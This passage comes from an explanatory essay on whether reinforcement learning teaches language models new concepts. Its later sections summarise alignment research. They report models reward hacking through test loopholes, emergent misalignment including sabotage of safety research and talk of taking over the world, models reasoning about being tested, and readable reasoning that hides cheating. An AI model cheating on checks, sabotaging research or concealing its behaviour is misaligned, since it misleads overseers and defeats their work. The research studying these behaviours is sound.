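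A model can also move further from its starting point without learning more. The chess model did so when it became more confident in wrong moves. In the comparison by Yue and colleagues, a longer run on the same problems reduced the range of problems the model could solve. The premise therefore holds only under some conditions, such as those in the grammar experiment, where the model could solve some problems only by finding a shorter method and the run lasted long enough for it to find one.

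### Where the extra compute goes

A developer with more RL compute can train on more problems or sample more attempts at each one. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the sampling budget and then levels off, so some of the extra compute should go to more attempts at existing problems. These attempts help the model find rare solutions, but they don't introduce ideas beyond those the problems call for. Once the best number levels off, additional compute has to go into something else, such as more problems or more updates.

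New tasks need new environments, each with a way to check the result. Epoch AI names a shortage of good RL environments as a possible limit on the growth of training compute. *ReSyn* (2026) generates environments automatically, as programs that set reasoning problems and verify the answers. A model trained on them scored 91.4% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 92.1% for a method that generated questions specifically for that field. So automatically generated tasks can be nearly as useful as targeted practice. But current base models already know grade-school mathematics well, so this result provides little evidence on whether RL can teach new concepts.

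Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which decisions led to the reward. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* describes the problem of using a single reward at the end of an extremely long attempt to update every token. If an agent writes a million tokens over several hours and its success depends on a decision that took 50 of them, it takes many attempts, each using a lot of compute, to show that the decision mattered.

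The chess experiment suggests that RL doesn't automatically extend a model's planning. During RL, the models' chains of thought came to include more varied and better candidate moves, but the lines of play hardly got longer. Few attempts contained all of the first four steps of a solution. Developers do appear to be using harder and longer tasks, as Cursor did for its Composer models, but a larger RL share doesn't guarantee this. A developer could multiply RL compute by ten and use all of it on a fixed set of competition problems.

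### What environments add to text

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the compute used to train AI, thinks RL can give models competence that they can't get from pretraining on natural data (text that people wrote for their own purposes). Suppose that spending only 5% of a developer's 10^28 FLOP on RL would be best for the skills both stages can teach. Nesov argues that RL might still take 70%, because developers will keep building environments for skills that only RL can teach, and those skills may matter more than a slight improvement in the others. Nesov expects natural text to run short at around 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, which would also push compute towards RL.

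Nesov's example of what RL adds is the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which RL made possible even for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Those results show that RL can produce a level of skill that pretraining has not. They are weaker evidence that RL teaches new concepts, because Olympiad problems can be solved with known mathematics, and models have read a great deal of it.

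An environment can contain information that no text does, and a model can learn it through RL. Suppose a company's internal software returns dates in an unusual order that nobody has documented. A model calls the software, sees the order, corrects its program and passes the test. Developers usually train the model only on the tokens it wrote, not on the software's replies. But attempts that handle the dates correctly earn rewards more often, so after enough practice the model writes the program correctly the first time.

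This is a new but narrow fact. A concept would have to apply more widely, like a general method for working out how undocumented software behaves. Pretraining text contains a lot of advice on debugging, so the base model probably knows much of that method already. The best support for the premise comes from AlphaZero, which learned chess concepts without any text. But few environments for language models are as accurate as a simulated chess game or take as little compute to run.

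Nesov's argument about spending could therefore be right even if RL teaches few new concepts. Developers would still have good reason to pay for RL that makes a model dependable at an unfamiliar job, even if the model already had every concept the job requires. The growing scarcity of text would also raise RL's share of compute, whatever RL teaches.

### Keeping rewards within reach

RL can use harder tasks only if the model sometimes succeeds at them. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, recommends training on tasks close to the limit of what the model can do. The model's developers used a stronger model from another company to generate and check solutions to difficult tasks, and this was part of what made those tasks learnable.

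Mid-training also helps. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding records of agents using tools to a model's mid-training data. The model then had a higher pass@k on τ²-Bench, a test in which agents serve customers. In the grammar experiment, RL merged shortening steps only if the model had already learned in pretraining to carry out chains of them.

If the total budget is fixed, a larger RL share leaves less compute for pretraining and mid-training, which help the model succeed often enough for RL to learn from the rewards. Suppose a cut in pretraining lowers a model's success rate on some task from 1% to 0.01%. RL then needs about 100 times as many attempts for each success. Shen and colleagues saw the same problem on a small scale, where RL improved a weakly pretrained chess model only a little.

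If the total compute budget grows, a developer can increase RL without cutting anything else, so RL conflicts less with other uses of compute. The case that more RL would teach new concepts is strongest under these conditions and when the tasks progress gradually from easy to hard. Without that progression, spending a larger share of compute on RL would mostly produce failed attempts.

### When RL's output becomes training data

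Text written by RL-trained models increasingly goes into earlier stages of the next model's training, so pretraining and RL are less separate than the whole argument assumes. The essayist Gwern, quoted in Willison (2025), saw this as much of the point of OpenAI's o1, because every problem o1 solves can become a training example for its successor once the dead ends in its reasoning are removed. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training data that included 850 billion tokens of reasoning text. Open-source models and the developer's own earlier model generated about half of that text, to prepare the new model for RL.

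Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, measured how much of an RL run's effect can be recovered from the text it produces. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with RL for 1,000 steps and saved every attempt, right or wrong. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate all the attempts in their original order, with one update per batch and no rewards. Throughout training, the second model's scores on four benchmarks stayed within about one percentage point of the original run's, on average.

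Imitating only the final batch of attempts from the RL run was often enough for a base model to nearly match the RL-trained one. On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, the base model scored 71.9 points below the RL-trained model, averaged over different numbers of attempts. Imitating the final batch narrowed the gap to 0.9 points. In the mathematics run, the final batch contained 4,096 attempts, 0.1% of the total. A smaller model, with 600 million parameters, also learned from the larger model's saved attempts, and on two benchmarks it did about as well as with ordinary distillation. A 360-million-parameter model, however, needed the last 50 batches to come within a point of its RL-trained version.

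Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the compute in RL goes into finding better responses, and comparatively little into learning them. This fits both views of RL. An elicitation theorist can say that a model that needs so few examples must have had most of the ability already, but RL could also have found a short new procedure that is easy to copy once written down. In either case, training on a small amount of text can transfer the result of a long RL run to another model, where it looks like something learned by imitation.

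Other work brings RL methods into pretraining itself:

- **Rewriting.** Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, had an existing post-trained model rewrite the next 128 tokens of a document and judge the rewrite against the original and the new model's own attempts. Training then favoured the best version. In continued pretraining of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, this improved factual accuracy by 36.2% relative to ordinary pretraining. Since the judge and rewriter were stronger than the model in training, some of this gain is probably distillation. *RePro* (2025) uses RL to train the rewriting model, with rewards for improving a web page's quality while staying faithful to its content.
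- **Thinking before predicting.** NVIDIA's *RLP* makes RL a pretraining objective. The model writes a short chain of thought before predicting the next token, and earns a reward if this makes the real token more likely. Any text can then serve as an RL task. After the same later training, a model that had gone through this stage kept a relative advantage of about 8%.
- **Mixing the stages.** Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, show that one kind of RL update can take the same form as imitation. Each correct attempt becomes a training example, weighted by one over the success rate, so a lone success among eight attempts counts eight times. They could then mix ordinary text, worked examples and the model's own successes in any proportion.

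Song and colleagues tested their method by training a 124-million-parameter model on logic puzzles. Mixing the sources gave higher accuracy than separate stages at the largest budgets, but lower accuracy at intermediate ones. On puzzles larger than any in training, mixing did better at almost every budget. The best mixed models scored lower than the best conventional model before RL but higher afterwards, so a model's score before RL is an imperfect guide to how well it will learn from RL. These experiments were very small. If large developers adopt such methods, the RL compute share will describe a mixture that changes during training, with no clear boundary between stages.

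RL's share of compute is hard to define when one model learns from another's output. Epoch AI asks whether the compute used to train a large model should count towards a smaller one that learns from its synthetic data. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on RL for one model and adds that model's solutions to the pretraining data of a second. The second model gets 100 units of pretraining and 20 of RL, so its RL share is 17%. If the first model's RL counts too, the share is 120 out of 220, or 55%.

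The same problem affects experiments that compare a base model with its RL-trained version. If the base model was pretrained on solutions that an earlier model found through RL, it may solve the problems without any RL of its own, and researchers using pass@k will attribute that ability to pretraining. RL could then seem to teach less with each generation, even if many of the methods originally came from RL. To measure this, researchers could pretrain two models on text that differs only in whether it includes solutions from RL-trained models, and compare their abilities before any RL.

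## What the answer means for models' character and goals

Whether RL draws out existing concepts or teaches new ones matters to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. If RL mostly selects from what a model learned by predicting human text, the model's motives should resemble those of the people and characters in that text, and researchers could use ordinary knowledge of people to anticipate them. If RL creates new mechanisms for earning rewards, a model could end up with goals that no person or character has ever had. Human motives are easier to look for, but they aren't always good, since the text also includes liars and tyrants.

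### The persona selection model

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, from February 2026, develops the first possibility. What a character in a novel says next depends on what the character believes and wants, so learning to predict text in pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which answers users' questions. According to the theory, the Assistant remains a human-like character, though an unusually knowledgeable and helpful one.

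Pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over the characters the Assistant might be, and each training example updates that distribution as evidence would. Suppose the distribution starts at 98% for a careful programmer and 2% for a malicious one. Suppose also that the careful programmer writes insecure code 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one example of insecure code raises the malicious programmer's probability to about 50%, and a second raises it to about 98%.

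Experiments show that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research.

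When Anthropic's instructions explicitly asked the model to cheat, its desire for world domination disappeared. This fix, called inoculation prompting, makes sense if training examples are evidence about character, because doing something odd on request reveals little about a person. If both programmers write insecure code 90% of the time when asked, seeing that code leaves the probability of the malicious one at 2%.

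*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes of internal activations detect emotional content as accurately in base models as in their instruction-tuned versions, so post-training did not create that information.

The theory allows post-training to teach new capabilities. No character in the pretraining data knows Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, for example, so the model has to learn it later. Under the theory, the model is learning that the Assistant knows the syntax. RL could teach many such skills without contradicting the theory.

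Goals that belong to none of a model's characters would be a bigger problem for the theory. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, and it learns to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole then behaves as if it had the goal of keeping the user talking, even though no single character has that goal.

The researchers also found a possible hint that the model has preferences even when it isn't writing as the Assistant. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, a dice problem for heads and a program for poisoning a city's water for tails. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. The Assistant's traits may affect what the model writes as other people, or post-training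 may have given the whole network a preference.

Anthropic is unsure whether the theory fully explains today's assistants and whether it will still hold as post-training grows. Anthropic noticed no decline in how well the theory predicted behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but it calls this an intuition and did not measure it.

### What more RL might do to the Assistant

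Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, expects heavy RL to reshape the Assistant. In the scenario, developers first make a model helpful, harmless and honest. They then train it intensively to complete long tasks, which gradually distorts that character. The model's concept of honesty shifts until it no longer counts a convenient turn of phrase as a lie. It also starts gathering resources to finish tasks, and doing so becomes a goal in itself.

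In an exchange with one of the theory's authors, Kokotajlo agreed that something descended from the Assistant would remain, but said it would look less and less like any character in the pretraining data. Similarly, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper descend from the same limb but look very different.

Others expect models to keep a human-like core after RL. One participant in these discussions argued that a base model gets most of its ability to pursue goals from predicting people, who pursue goals all the time. RL would expand this ability, because adapting it is easier than building a second one from nothing, so the model's character would become distorted but stay partly human.

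That participant was answering a critic who had argued that RL has already moved models away from pretraining. The critic's evidence was that the exact wording of a prompt matters much less than it used to. The participant replied that models now respond to prompts more as a person would. The critic's observation therefore fits both views.

Steven Byrnes, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), compares RL's contribution to an elephant and imitation's to Mount Everest. Suppose random text would complete a task once in 10^100 attempts. If imitation raises the success rate to once in 1,000 and RL then raises it to 90%, imitation has supplied about 322 bits of selection and RL about 10. Byrnes agrees that those last 10 bits matter greatly in practice.

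Byrnes thinks the two kinds of learning also lead to different characters. An imitator does what a person would do in the same situation, while an RL agent finds whatever scores highest, so a penalty for lying teaches it not to get caught. Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will be ruthless by default, because only a search for actions that achieve desired outcomes can take an AI far beyond human knowledge. Byrnes expects ASI to come from a different kind of AI than language models, but thinks a language model modified to search this way would have the same problem. Byrnes sees today's models as mostly imitators with some human niceness, which more RL will dilute at an unknown rate.

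Counting bits is a poor way to estimate RL's effect on motives. One reader objected that much of the information models learn in pretraining, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, has nothing to do with goals. Changing a model's goals might take very few bits. Byrnes agreed that such facts are unrelated to goals but replied that models also learn goals in pretraining. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a sentence about putting on a coat, and once it has tools, the same prediction can become an action.

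People also learn by trial and error, but most are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts, which nobody yet knows how to build into an AI. Those who expect the human-like core to survive are in effect counting on a model's imitation of these instincts to persist through heavy RL.

### Odd language in models' reasoning

Pretraining and SFT fit a model's reasoning to written examples. RLVR usually checks only the final answer, so it doesn't reward readable reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and later models have produced stranger text. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes OpenAI's o3 repeating phrases such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". That repetition was relatively rare before o3's alignment training, so RL for capabilities is probably not the only cause.

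*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a milder example from Claude: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. The paper also cites Jose's finding that removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably lowers performance, so these passages seem to help the model even though people can't read them.

To find out when such drift occurs, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on grade-school math, with five SFT runs and five RLVR runs for each. They then showed other models the beginning of a solution, without the question, and had them guess its final answer. They counted the reasoning as more readable when the answer was easier to guess.

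| Base model | Correct before training | Correct after RLVR | Readability after RLVR, compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | Lower |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | Lower |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | About the same |

Sullivan and Koller conclude that a model's language drifts when RL has to discover new behaviour. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. When the same Llama or Gemma model was trained in separate RL runs, the resulting models had more trouble following one another's reasoning than models from separate SFT runs did, which suggests that each RL run changed the model's language in a different way.

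However, these results do not show that Llama and Gemma learned anything outside their accessible support. Llama's 8% is an average success rate, and Sullivan and Koller do not report how many problems it could solve given hundreds of attempts at each. Because the comparison includes only three models, some other peculiarity of Qwen could also explain the difference.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn. They define drift as the KL divergence of the model's output, including both its reasoning and its final answer, from human language. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80% of the time and give one particular wrong answer the other 20%. A model that gives the wrong answer once in a million attempts has a drift of about 2.3, and one that gives it once in a trillion attempts has a drift of about 5.0. Drift grows without limit as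 the model becomes more accurate, even if it reasons in perfect English. The proof therefore doesn't show that a highly accurate model must become unreadable.

Byrnes draws the opposite lesson, that models' reasoning suggests RL has changed them much less than imitation has, because most of it is still readable even though RL does little to keep it so. A reader objected that mathematicians also express new ideas in familiar words. Byrnes replied that after years of study, a mathematician's notes would be unreadable to her teenage self, so readable reasoning rules out a complete transformation. That seems right, but a change of goals could be far smaller than that.

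### When cheating spreads

RL reinforces any cheating that the checker scores as real work, as when Composer 2.5 recovered deleted code from a cache file. Researchers call this reward hacking. If the persona selection model is right, training a model to cheat should make it worse in other ways, because people who cheat tend to have other faults. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that Anthropic found this consistently across its tests, but attempts to reproduce the finding have had mixed results.

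In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming tasks with three loopholes, one of which let a program exit before the tests ran. When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most settings.

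Learning to cheat did not consistently lead to other bad behavior. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model behaved badly in 65% of trials of a test called Frame Colleague, but in only 2.5% of trials with questions from Betley and colleagues. A copy trained with the same RL but without loopholes also became slightly more misaligned, so cheating may not explain the whole increase.

Unexpectedly, penalising models for moving away from the starting model made their reasoning more often describe an honest attempt at the problem, even though they still cheated. A model's written reasoning can thus be readable and human-sounding without revealing what the model is doing. The penalised models also showed less misalignment elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues suspect that these models had memorised the trick rather than reasoning their way to it, which might explain the lower misalignment.

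*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced both the spread of misalignment and its reduction by inoculation prompting. It also tried to inoculate a model by training it on synthetic documents, but this failed, even though the model's behaviour suggested that it had absorbed the intended belief. The failure counts somewhat against the persona selection model, which predicts that documents about the Assistant should shape its character much as examples of its behaviour do. But the belief may have been too shallow to have an effect, as the paper's title suggests.

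OpenAI saw a different pattern near the end of RL aimed at capabilities. In some scenarios, models reasoned elaborately about whether they were being tested and what the test would reward. For instance, a model might correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that it rewarded obeying every instruction. When models misbehaved, OpenAI found no villainous persona in their reasoning, according to a passage quoted in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*.

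This resembles Byrnes's RL agent more than a character who has turned bad. But many students also try to work out what an examiner wants, so the persona selection model can explain this behaviour too. "The Persona Selection Model" even attributes some very un-human mistakes, such as contradicting oneself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, to a poor simulation of a human-like character. A theory this flexible is hard to refute unless its supporters say in advance which behaviour would count against it.

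### New skills and new goals

A model can gain new skills without new goals. Learning to nest string functions gave a model a new procedure, but there is no reason to think it changed the model's goals. Emergent misalignment seems to change a model's goals without adding skills, since a base model can already write a villain's lines and training makes the Assistant produce them. So evidence that RL only elicits existing abilities doesn't guarantee safety, because RL could elicit a bad character. A model that did learn new concepts could also use them for the same goals as before.

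You often can't tell from a model's behaviour during training which goal it has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an RL agent rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin, but both goals lead to the same behaviour unless someone moves the coin.

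Højmark and colleagues propose giving a language model contrasting beliefs to measure whether it seeks reward. For example, researchers could train one copy to believe that graders prefer short answers and another to believe that graders prefer long ones. If the length of the answers changes to match these beliefs, the model is probably trying to please the grader, and if it stays the same, the model is more likely trying to answer well.

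### What would tell the views apart

The most useful experiment would give copies of one base model increasing amounts of RL on the same kinds of tasks, then test their behaviour outside those tasks. If the persona selection model holds, faults should still occur together as they do in people, so a model that learns to cheat should also become more deceitful in other situations. Inoculation prompting should also keep working after long RL runs. If Byrnes is right, models should become more ruthless with more RL and exploit whatever the reward allows, even in ways that fit no recognisable type of person.

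Kokotajlo's view predicts that internal features that once responded to dishonesty in human text will gradually stop responding to some kinds of lie, a change researchers could trace through saved copies of the model. If RL instead expands a human-like core, suppressing the features for human-like characters should badly weaken a heavily trained model's pursuit of long-term goals but leave skills such as arithmetic largely intact. If the model pursued those goals just as well without the features, RL would probably have built a separate mechanism for pursuing them.
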